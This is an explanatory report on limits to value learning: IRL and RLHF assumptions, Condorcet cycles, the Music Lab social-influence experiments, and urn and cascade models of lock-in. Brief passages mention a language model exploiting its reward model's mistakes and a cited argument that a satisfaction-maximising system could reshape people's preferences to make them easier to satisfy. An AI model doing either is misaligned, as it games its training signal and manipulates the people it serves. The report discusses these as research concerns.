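# Unpredictable collective preferences as a limit on value learning

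## What would a machine have to learn to serve what people want?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI that infers what people want or value from their choices, ratings or statements, and then acts on it. It addresses a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In chess the reward is easy to specify, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but most of what people want is harder to put into numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and warns that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

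So researchers try to learn the reward function from people. This function is a rule that represents what a person wants by giving each outcome a number. How well learning it can work depends partly on engineering and partly on people. If a population's preferences depend on chance events, on what others chose first or on how a question is phrased, some of what a machine needs to learn may not exist or may be impossible to know in time, even if the machine learns very well.

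### Learning from choices and from comparisons

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It means finding a reward that would make sense of observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning means finding the best behaviour for a given reward. In outline, a researcher records what people did in various situations, proposes a reward function, predicts how someone pursuing that reward would have acted, and adjusts the function until the predictions match the record. The researcher can then use the reward function to train a machine for situations that nobody demonstrated.

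Inverse reinforcement learning works at scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the project used 110 million trips, which revealed how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

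Ng and Russell already saw the main trouble, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all. Less trivially, take any true reward $r(x,a)$ for doing action $a$ in situation $x$, pick any function $h$ that attaches a number to each situation, and define

$$r_h(x,a) = r(x,a) - h(x) + \beta\,E[h(y)]$$

Here $y$ is the situation the action leads to, $E$ is the average over possible next situations, weighted by their probabilities, and $\beta$ is the discount on future rewards. The bonus for arriving somewhere cancels against the penalty for leaving it, so the best behaviour stays the same and we cannot tell $r$ from $r_h$ using any record of that behaviour. But if the environment changes, the best behaviour under $r$ can differ from the best behaviour under $r_h$. Rawat and Rust give the example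 of a self-driving car whose reward function works well in city traffic but fails in the countryside.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, asks for judgements instead of demonstrations. In the version by Christiano and colleagues a system acts, a person watches pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picks the better one, and a neural network fits a reward function to the picks while the system trains against it. The network treats each pick as a noisy reading of an underlying score:

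$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

where $R$ is the total predicted reward over a clip. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead 88%. The researchers also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip even when one clip is far better. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot new behaviours such as a backflip.

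For language models, the process has an extra stage at the start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how developers first tune the model on good example answers, then train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

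Both methods usually assume that preferences exist before anyone measures them and do not change. The formula for comparisons has a fixed $R$ for each clip, with noise around it. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a single $r$ for the whole record. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, traced these premises back through economics and control theory. They list the premises that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured, along with the working belief that drift over time and between contexts does no harm. They point out that a rater's preferences may shift over a long labelling session, while training treats each label as independent.

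*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a more everyday example. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. With a single fixed reward function, we cannot even ask which request should count.

The assumption that preferences are stable has some support. Rawat and Rust mention an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes outside its training data, which would hardly be possible if drivers' tastes in roads changed from day to day. But route choice is a favourable case because the goal is clear, the choice recurs often, and drivers get quick feedback.

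### One person, a population, a collective outcome

"What people want" can mean several things, and much of the argument about prediction depends on which meaning is used. It can mean an individual preference, such as one listener's preference for one song over another. It can also mean the pattern of those preferences across a population, where perhaps 30% of listeners would pick a given song if they couldn't see anyone else's choice. Or it can mean a collective outcome, such as the song that tops the chart or the proposal that wins a majority.

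A voting rule or social process is needed to turn a pattern of individual preferences into a collective outcome, and the choice of rule can change the outcome. Suppose four voters rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. But if the same rankings are used to compare the options two at a time, B wins, beating A 5–4 and C 7–2.

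RLHF contains a rule of this kind, though developers seldom choose it deliberately. Rawat argues that pooling comparisons from many raters yields a score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, rather than a neutral "human preference". In some settings, the pooling behaves like a Borda count, in which options earn points according to their place in each voter's ranking. Rawat also describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the reward model has to score answers as a weighted sum of their features, standard training can rank one answer above another even if every rater preferred the second.

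### When there is no collective ranking to find

Sometimes the majority has no ranking of the options, so no rule could recover one. Suppose a town can afford one new amenity and three residents vote on it.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Chloe | Pool | Park | Library |

The park beats the library 2–1, the library beats the pool 2–1, and the pool beats the park 2–1. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent and never changes. No reward function can match these preferences, because it would have to give the park a higher number than the library, the library a higher number than the pool, and the pool a higher number than the park.

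Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, ties aside, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of answers exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In their simulation with three options, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produced a cycle. If at least three raters draw their rankings at random, the chance of a cycle among $n$ answers is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. This bound quickly approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers to any prompt.

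It is less clear how far this applies to real raters. The proof allows some answers to be more popular than others, but only within fixed bounds, and raters who agree that most of the candidate answers are bad would presumably produce fewer cycles. A cycle also doesn't always affect the choice a system has to make. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 51% to 53%, so a system that only needs the best answer can ignore the cycle.

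A Condorcet cycle is a different problem from unpredictability. Suppose the town votes in two rounds. If the park faces the library first, the park wins that round and then loses to the pool. If the library faces the pool first, the park wins in the end, and if the pool faces the park first, the library does. Anyone who knows the three rankings and the agenda can name the winner in advance. A hit song, by contrast, is hard to predict, but afterwards everyone can see which song topped the chart. More data about Ana, Ben and Chloe would not remove the cycle, so the town needs a rule for choosing despite it, such as a lottery or a fixed agenda.

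### Unpredictable given what?

A failed forecast has two possible explanations. The forecaster may have made poor use of the information, or the information may not have contained the answer. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, draw the line between the best known performance and the best possible one. The distinction has a standard mathematical form. Let $Y$ be the outcome, for instance a song's final share of downloads, let $X$ be everything the forecaster may use, and let $f(X)$ be the forecast. The average squared error then splits in two:

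$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[(E[Y|X] - f(X))^2\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)\big]$$

The first term on the right is reducible error, the gap between the actual forecast and the best forecast anyone could make from $X$. Better models and more training examples shrink it. The second term is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among cases with the same $X$, which no model can reduce using $X$ alone.

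But irreducible error depends on what information we choose to include in $X$, and adding more can lower it, sometimes to zero. For a fair die, the best forecast before the throw is 3.5, with an irreducible squared error of about 2.9. Adding a record of a million earlier throws doesn't change that error, but seeing the die after it lands reduces it to zero.

Now imagine a website with two equally good songs. The first visitor picks one at random and every later visitor downloads whichever song is ahead. One song ends up with everything. An analyst who knows all about the songs and the visitors' tastes, but has no log of the first download, can do no better than a coin toss. The analyst's position looks just like the gambler's, yet the reasons differ. Nothing the gambler can measure before the throw settles the result. On the website an ordinary, recordable event did settle it, and nobody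 wrote it down. (Before the first visitor arrived, of course, the analyst really was in the gambler's position.)

This is why it matters when a forecast is made. Hofman and colleagues distinguish *ex ante* prediction, which uses only what could be known before the process starts, from "peeking", where the forecaster watches the early stages first. Peeking generally gives much better results, but the forecaster is then predicting which things already spreading will keep spreading, and no longer explaining what made them spread.

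They also describe two imaginary extremes. In "skill world", success depends almost entirely on an item's intrinsic quality, so anyone who could measure that quality could predict success almost perfectly. In "luck world", even a perfect predictor does little better than guessing the average every time. Where a real market lies between the two is an empirical question, and poor forecasts alone can't answer it, because the models may simply be poor. Some human behaviour is fairly predictable. The same essay cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time.

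### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that unpredictable collective preferences limit value learning has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, there is no fact about collective preferences for a machine to learn. In the weak form, some of what people will want cannot be forecast, even if there are facts about it later.

The Condorcet cycle gives the strong form some support, since there is no fact about which amenity the majority in the town above ranks first. But a machine could still learn the three individual rankings and the three pairwise results. Defending the strong form would require showing either that there are also no facts about what individuals prefer, or that only the final collective outcome counts as what people want. Both are substantial claims, and unpredictable outcomes alone don't establish either.

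The weak form needs much less support, and the Music Lab experiments already provide it for one kind of outcome. In those experiments, separate groups were offered the same songs and made different ones into hits. Even if the weak form is true, a machine can still learn how likely each outcome is, how much people like each option when they choose alone, and the outcome itself once it has arrived. An assistant that can wait and ask doesn't need to forecast what people will want. The weak form limits a system that has to act before people have made up their minds, or whose action is hard to undo.

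### Where the learning can go wrong

A system can be wrong about what people want, or fail to learn it at all, for at least five reasons, and no single fix works for all of them.

The simplest obstacle is too little data. Collecting more of the same data may not help, since another million trips through the same city will never distinguish $r$ from $r_h$. More varied data can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone act in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

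Answers can also be noisy. A person with a settled preference may misread the question or press the wrong button, though such slips average out over repeated answers. It is hard to know how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from these slips. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with human judgements only about 60 to 75% of the time, but the remaining disagreement combines slips, real differences between raters and the shortcomings of the models.

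A deeper problem arises when people construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Averaging many answers then only averages over wordings and moods, because there is no settled preference to recover. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a related effect in a human study, where priming people to hold different beliefs about what an agent could do changed the preferences they gave about its behaviour. They may not have been constructing those preferences on the spot, since someone with fixed goals might sensibly judge a risky route differently for a clumsy robot and a skilled one. But the recorded comparisons still depended on people's beliefs about the agent as well as on the two items they were shown.

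Path dependence affects the collective outcome rather than the individual. That outcome depends on the order of early events, as with the first download on the imaginary website, so complete knowledge of the people and the options isn't enough to predict it. Following events as they happen helps, but that is no longer predicting in advance.

Finally, the learner may change the preferences it is trying to measure. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained to maximise people's satisfaction can have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. More data alone doesn't solve this problem, because the system helped produce that data.

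## Does the same crowd pick the same favourites twice?

Path dependence is hard to study because a real market runs only once. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. It may have succeeded through luck, or the publishers may have misjudged what readers wanted, and the sales figures fit both explanations. Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that finding out which is right would mean rewinding the world to publication day and running history again several times. Researchers at Columbia University built a website, Music Lab, that let them do this on a small scale for songs.

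### Eight runs of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, report two experiments with a total of 14,341 participants, most of them American teenagers and young adults from a website called Bolt. Both experiments used the same 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. A student-radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of them. The researchers also asked participants whether they had heard of three similar bands whose songs weren't included, and of an invented band called Peter on Fire. About 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, more than for two of the three real bands.

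Visitors saw a menu of band and song names. Clicking on a name played the song, and visitors then rated it from one to five stars and chose whether to download it for free. They could try as many songs as they liked. The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. About 1,400 people in each experiment were in the independent condition, where the menu showed only names. The rest were in eight parallel worlds of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, counting only downloads in the same world. Every count started at zero.

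The eight worlds had the same songs and the same starting conditions, and random assignment gave them, on average, the same kind of visitors. If popularity depended only on the songs and the visitors' tastes, the same songs should have been the most popular in every world, apart from sampling error.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a list, which the website sorted from most to least downloaded in the eight worlds. Download counts swayed people in both experiments, but much more in the second. A visitor to a grid world had about a 20% chance of trying the song currently in the lead and a 7% chance of trying a song of average popularity. In a list world, the chances were almost 50% for the leading song and about 5% for an average one.

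Different songs became hits in different worlds. Salganik reports in his book *Bit by Bit* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. But Salganik and colleagues found that the songs people chose most when choosing alone never did very badly in the worlds, and the songs they chose least never did extremely well, though almost any other result was possible.

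### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured a song's popularity by its market share $m_i$, meaning its downloads divided by all downloads in its world. To measure how unequal a world was, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. For $S$ songs it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S} m_k}$$

$G$ is the average gap in market share across all pairs of songs, rescaled. It is 0 when all songs have equal shares, and 47/48, or about 0.98, when one song in a market of 48 gets every download.

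Inequality doesn't imply unpredictability. The same song could win by a mile in all eight worlds, and then anyone who had seen one world could forecast the others. So the researchers needed a second measure that compares worlds. For song $i$, with share $m_{i,j}$ in world $j$ and $W$ worlds altogether, they took the average gap between pairs of worlds, and then averaged over songs:

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{W}\sum_{k=j+1}^{W}|m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{\binom{W}{2}}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} u_i$$

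Here is the calculation for two invented songs from a longer menu, in three worlds.

| Song | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Gaps (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Average gap $u_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 1% | 6, 9, 3 | 6.0 points |
| B | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 points |

For these two songs, $U$ is the average of 6.0 and 1.3, or about 3.7 percentage points. With eight worlds, there are 28 pairs to compare instead of three. A song with the same share in every world scores zero. Its share may still be hard to forecast, but someone with enough information might be able to do it.

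*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports the unpredictability values from the original experiments, and Salganik and Watts report the Gini coefficients.

| Experiment | Gini, choosing alone | Gini, eight worlds | $U$, choosing alone | $U$, eight worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
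| List | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.4 points | 1.27 points |

The average song has a share of 1/48, or 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.27 points between list worlds is about 60% of an average song's share. In both experiments, visible counts increased inequality and unpredictability ($p < 0.01$).

The evidence that stronger influence causes more unpredictability is weaker. Unpredictability rose by more than 50% from the grid to the list, but the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p \approx 0.06$). The researchers ran the two experiments one after the other, so visitors weren't randomly assigned between them, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. They doubt that this mattered much. The comparison between people who saw counts and people who didn't avoids this problem because the website assigned visitors to those groups at random.

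### The crowd without a chart

Calculating $U$ requires at least two groups, but each experiment had only one independent group, made up of people choosing alone. The researchers made this group twice the size of each world so that they could split it at random into two halves of about 700 people. They measured how far each song's share differed between the halves and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

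The halves nearly agreed, with an average difference of half a point or less per song. Sampling error alone could explain that difference. Each half made roughly 800 downloads in the grid experiment and 1,100 in the list experiment. If every download were a separate draw, with a fixed probability for each song, two groups of that size would differ by about half a point per song by chance.

So the popularity of these songs was unpredictable, but the researchers could measure their independent appeal, meaning how often people chose them without seeing anyone else's choices. (The 2006 paper calls this "quality".) Recruiting more people would have made the measurement more precise. With 700 people, the sampling error is 0.4 points, and two songs in the list experiment's independent group typically differed by only about 0.8 points. That is precise enough to tell clear favourites from duds, but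 not to rank songs with similar appeal.

More people would not have done the same for popularity. Krumme and colleagues simulated the list experiment and let it run from 2,500 listens to 100,000. The difference between groups choosing alone almost vanished, while the difference between worlds with visible counts only fell from 1.2 points to 0.83. (They report that the independent figure fell to 1% of its earlier value, which looks too low, since ordinary sampling error would shrink to about a sixth. The contrast would survive the correction.)

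Averaging over many worlds does make the rankings more consistent. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds of each experiment, and the averages from the grid and the list correlated at 0.93, although different people had made the choices. They speculate that the average over thousands of worlds would be strongly related to independent appeal. A system learning what people like would do better to ask them separately than to rely on a sales chart, which records only one world.

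The agreement between halves also describes the group, and we can infer little from it about any one listener. The halves would have agreed just as well if every visitor had chosen by rolling a die with the same weights. And both halves visited the site during the same few weeks, so we can't know from the split whether the songs' appeal would have lasted a year.

### How far does appeal predict popularity?

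Salganik and Watts measured how much knowing each song's independent appeal improves predictions of its market share. They defined the error as the sum of the absolute gaps between predicted and actual shares over all 48 songs, so it can range from 0 to 2. Guessing 1/48 for every song in a list world gives an error of 0.77. Using each song's share in the independent condition as the guess gives 0.65, an improvement of only 16%.

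Some of the other 84% is reducible. Social influence widens the differences between songs, so a favourite tends to take a larger share in a list world than among people choosing alone, and a forecaster could correct for that.

The disagreement between worlds gives a firmer lower limit. Two list worlds differed by 1.27 percentage points per song, which adds up to 0.61 over the 48 songs. Nothing distinguishes the two worlds before the start, so a forecaster has to make the same forecast for both. Because the worlds end up 0.61 apart, even the best possible forecast has to miss by about 0.30 on average, which is 40% of the error from guessing 1/48 for every song. Measured this way, between 40% and 84% of that error was irreducible in the list experiment, however much the forecaster knew about the songs and the visitors.

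This limit applies only before the process starts. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, derived a rule that often identifies the eventual winner early on. The rule also worked on similar data that they hadn't used to construct it.

### A different crowd

The 2009 study repeated the list experiment with 2,930 people from a different pool. The researchers recruited most of them by emailing participants in an earlier, unrelated web study. In this group, 63% were at least 25, compared with 10% in the original list experiment (Salganik 2008, *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*). They listened to about twice as many songs per person as the original participants and gave them 2.6 stars on average instead of 3.3. There were only enough people for two parallel worlds and an independent group.

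Visible counts again made popularity more unequal and less predictable, so the effect isn't limited to teenagers. But different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", by Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original list worlds. With the older crowd it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. The songs' independent appeal in the two pools correlated at only 0.37. Sampling error lowers that figure, but it still suggests that a song's appeal depends partly on the audience.

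Knowing the songs' independent appeal cut the forecasting error by 38% with the older crowd and by 16% with the other. Salganik and Watts suspect that unpredictability fell because people tried more songs, which kept good ones from going unnoticed. If that's right, how much unpredictability limits value learning depends partly on how much people explore before they choose.

Knowing how songs had fared in the other crowd's worlds was almost useless. It reduced the error by 2% when the researchers used the older crowd to forecast the younger one, and increased it by 3% when they did the reverse. The other crowd's independent choices were a better guide than its charts. A chart from another crowd reflects both that crowd's different tastes and the chance events that shaped its ranking, and a forecaster who sees only the chart can't separate the two.

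### Turning the chart upside down

In these experiments the early leads arose by accident. In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts created false leads on purpose, in an experiment with 12,207 participants. They first let a normal list world run until 752 people had visited (the figure is from Salganik, Dodds and Watts's 2008 slides, *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets*). Then they made three copies of it. One copy carried on with the true counts. In the other two they reversed the counts, giving the most downloaded song the count of the least downloaded, the second song the count of the second from last, and so on. This raised the count shown for "It Does What Its Told", by Go Mordecai, from 10 downloads to 31. New visitors then chose songs as usual, and the website added their downloads to the false counts.

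For most songs on the upside-down chart, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. This recovery fits the self-correcting dynamic in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, where people who resist the crowd give others reason to do the same. We don't know how much further the recovery would have gone, because the researchers stopped the experiment in August 2005 to present their results, which revealed the manipulation. By then, only about ten new people were arriving each day.

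The false chart also had a cost, which we can work out from the totals in Salganik's data release.

| What visitors saw | Participants | Songs tried per person | Downloads per person | Share of listens leading to a download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chart | 2,015 | 7.2 | 1.44 | 20.1% |
| Upside-down chart, first copy | 2,014 | 6.2 | 1.09 | 17.6% |
| Upside-down chart, second copy | 1,970 | 6.4 | 1.10 | 17.1% |
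| No chart | 3,997 | 7.5 | 1.27 | 16.9% |

People with the upside-down chart downloaded about 24% fewer songs each than people with the true chart, and about 14% fewer than people with no chart. They tried fewer songs and were less likely than people with the true chart to want the ones they tried.

The false chart produced fewer downloads than the true one, which is some evidence against the strong claim that there is no fact about collective preferences for a machine to learn. If people simply wanted whatever was popular, the two charts should have produced the same number of downloads. The shortfall suggests that visitors had tastes of their own, which the false chart served badly. A system could in principle detect this from the drop in downloads, without knowing what the true chart would have looked like.

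### From 48 songs to a real market

Salganik and colleagues say that their market was unlike real ones. It had no advertising, critics or radio, the list of songs was short and fixed, and visitors could take part only once and weren't supposed to discuss the songs. They expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory. They add that any information passing between worlds, such as a friend recommending a song, would have made the worlds more alike, so the measured unpredictability is probably an underestimate.

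Collective preferences may be more predictable for other kinds of choice. The songs were unknown and free, and the median participant tried one song and downloaded none. They had little to go on except a name and a download count, and little reason to search further. Someone choosing a school or a medical treatment has more at stake and usually knows more at the outset. But the researchers expect unpredictability to grow when the options are closer in quality, which could easily be the case for serious choices too. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

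### Liking or attention?

A more basic objection is that downloads don't measure only how much people like a song. Visitors had to try a song before they could download it, so a song could fail because people disliked it or because they never heard it. Krumme and colleagues argue that social influence in Music Lab affected only whether visitors tried a song, partly through its position on the screen, and not whether they downloaded it once they had tried it.

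Salganik's data release lets us check one song from the grid experiment, "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky. The independent group was about twice the size of each world.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | World 6 | World 7 | World 8 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | 61 | 48 | 60 | 124 | 64 | 74 | 92 | 84 | 164 |
| Downloads | 15 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 14 | 25 | 37 | 28 | 44 |
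| Downloads per listen | 25% | 21% | 30% | 32% | 22% | 34% | 40% | 33% | 27% |

Downloads of the same song varied fourfold between worlds with the same kind of people. The number of listens varied far more than chance would explain. The share of listeners who downloaded the song ranged from 21% to 40%, but each world had so few listeners that sampling error could explain the difference. For this song, most of the unpredictability seems to lie in who heard it.

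One song can't prove the general claim, and Krumme and colleagues' evidence for it is indirect. They found that among people choosing alone, how often visitors tried a song was unrelated to how often listeners then downloaded it ($R^2 = 0.012$). A catchy name is therefore a poor guide to whether people will like the music, but this doesn't show that a high download count has no effect on listeners' judgement. The results from the upside-down chart hint that it might have one. The chart steered people towards songs that earlier visitors had mostly passed over, yet they downloaded a slightly larger share of what they heard than people with no chart did, perhaps because the inflated counts made some listeners a little more generous.

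If Krumme and colleagues are mostly right, Music Lab is weaker evidence about changing tastes than it first appears. Salganik and Watts describe their explanation as a social version of constructed preference, in which other people's choices help form the preferences someone expresses. On the attention account, listeners' tastes could be the same in every world even though they happened to hear different songs. The chart is equally hard to forecast either way, but on the attention account there is a stable preference for a machine to learn.

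The objection applies to independent appeal as well. People choosing alone also used names to decide what to hear, so a song's share in the independent condition partly reflects its title. Downloads per listen are a better guide to how much people liked a song. In the grid experiment, they correlated at 0.87 with the songs' average star ratings. To calculate them, a system needs a record of what people tried and turned down as well as what they chose, and a sales chart shows only what they chose.

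## When does an early lead last, and when does it fade?

Music Lab's worlds produced different hits, yet the best songs had begun to recover from the upside-down chart by the time that experiment stopped. A chance lead may therefore last or fade, depending on how strongly each person's choice responds to the choices before it. If such leads fade, a machine that waits can learn what people like from popularity, but if they last, the chart remains partly a record of accidents.

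### An urn with no preferences

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each draw is like a customer with no tastes copying a randomly chosen earlier customer.

The chance of two reds in the first two draws is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same pattern holds for any number of draws. A particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so

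$$P(k \text{ reds in } n \text{ draws}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The share of red settles down because each new ball makes up a smaller part of the total. In an urn of 10,000 balls, one more ball moves the share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Someone who knows everything about the urn at the start can do no better than forecast 50%, and will miss by 25 percentage points on average.

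The early draws help a lot in predicting the final share. The first colour drawn ends up in the majority in three runs out of four. If seven of the first ten draws are red, the best forecast of red's final share is 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. After 100 draws in similar proportions, the standard deviation is below 5 points.

The final share also varies less when the urn starts with more balls. Hisakado and Mori (2009), in *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model*, treat the urn as an election in which every voter copies earlier voters. The final share then follows a beta distribution set by the initial votes. Starting with ten balls of each colour instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the final share from 29 percentage points to 11.

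The strong claim from the start of the report is true of the customers in this urn model, because they have a history of choices but no preferences for a machine to learn.

### When sensible people ignore what they know

In 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, as well as Banerjee, described how copying can also arise among people who have evidence of their own. Suppose one of two restaurants is better, and each diner has a private tip that is right two times out of three. Diners arrive one at a time and see where earlier diners went. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own tip.

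If the first two diners choose restaurant A, the third should choose A even if their own tip was for B, since two tips outweigh one. The fourth diner knows that the third would have chosen A either way, so that choice adds no information. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade. With these numbers, the crowd ends up in the worse restaurant one time in five.

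Pooling the tips of a large crowd would almost certainly identify the better restaurant, but after the second diner, people's choices no longer reveal their tips. A system could therefore learn which restaurant is better by asking the diners about their tips, but not by counting customers.

### What a lead needs in order to last

Real people may be less ready to follow others than the diners in this theory. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt set out how much following a lasting lead requires in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). Take two options, and call one inferior if no more than half of people would choose it when both are equally popular. The inferior option can keep its lead only if

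$$P(\text{next person chooses it}) \ge \text{its share of choices so far}$$

An option's share of all choices is an average, so it falls whenever the option's share of new choices is lower. If an option has 95% of past choices and gets 80% of the new ones, its overall share falls.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose option A if they couldn't see earlier choices, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. The second group compromises between their own tastes and the crowd, so 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%. The table continues the example with more groups of equal size.

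| Group | A's share when the group arrives | Share of the group choosing A | A's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 54% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 51% | 33% | 49% |

Most new people choose B from the third group onwards, but A stays at the top of the chart until the seventh group. Recent choices are therefore a better guide to people's tastes than running totals.

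### How slowly a lead can fade

We can generalise the example with a simple linear model. It is an illustration, and real responses need not follow a straight line. Let $a$ be an option's independent appeal, $x_n$ its share after $n$ choices, and $s$ the weight people give to the crowd, from 0 to 1. The chance that the next person chooses the option is

$$p_{n+1} = (1-s)\,a + s\,x_n$$

One new choice moves the share by $1/(n+1)$ of the distance between that choice and the current share. On average, therefore,

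$$E[x_{n+1}] - a = \left(1 - \frac{1-s}{n+1}\right)\big(E[x_n] - a\big)$$

Multiplying these factors together shows that the expected gap between popularity and independent appeal shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-s)}$.

| Weight on the crowd, $s$ | Gap left after a hundredfold rise in choices | Rise in choices needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4 times |
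| 0.9 | 63% | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 100% | never halves |

With $s = 1$, the model is the Pólya urn, and an early lead doesn't shrink on average. With any smaller $s$, the lead eventually disappears, but this can take a very long time. If $s$ is 0.9 and 1,000 people have chosen, halving the lead takes about a million choices.

Hisakado and Mori derive the same exponent for an election in which a fraction of voters copy and the rest vote independently. They also find that random differences between runs shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, like ordinary sampling error, while copiers are a minority, but only as fast as the gap does once copiers are a majority. A process can therefore have a predictable final outcome and still be unpredictable throughout the period that matters, since elections close and songs go out of fashion.

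### When a lead can last

A lead can last without complete copying if people's response to popularity isn't a straight line. An option's share tends to rise when the next person's chance of choosing it is higher than its current share, and to fall when that chance is lower. On a graph of the chance against the current share, the two are equal along the diagonal. The linear model's straight line crosses the diagonal once, so the share has only one place to settle. An S-shaped curve can cross three times, which gives two stable shares with a tipping point between them.

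Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, turned van de Rijt's condition into a theorem. (He is one of the authors.) Under mild assumptions, lasting lock-in on the less appealing option is possible exactly when the curve rises above the diagonal somewhere to the right of 50%. One standard S-shaped curve they discuss is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1+d}{1-d}\,e^{b(1-2x)}}$$

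where $b$ is the strength of influence and $d$ is the gap in support when the options are equally popular. If $d$ is 0.2, the less appealing option gets 40% of choices at a tie. With $b$ below about 3, it always loses in the end. With $b = 4$, its share can settle at about 1% or about 96%, and the tipping point is at 60%. If its share is 55%, half of new people choose it and it slips back. If its share is 65%, about 69% choose it and the lead grows.

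This is a milder kind of unpredictability than the urn's, because someone who knows the curve can name the two possible outcomes in advance, even though they can't predict which one will happen.

In *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) had people answer two-choice quiz questions in turn, some of them after seeing earlier answers. With about 50 people in a sequence, convergence became extremely slow as the share who could copy approached 100%. The researchers then simulated a million people following the copying rule they had measured, and found that outcomes could split into two separate peaks. The accuracy of this simulated split depends on whether the rule holds far beyond 50 people.

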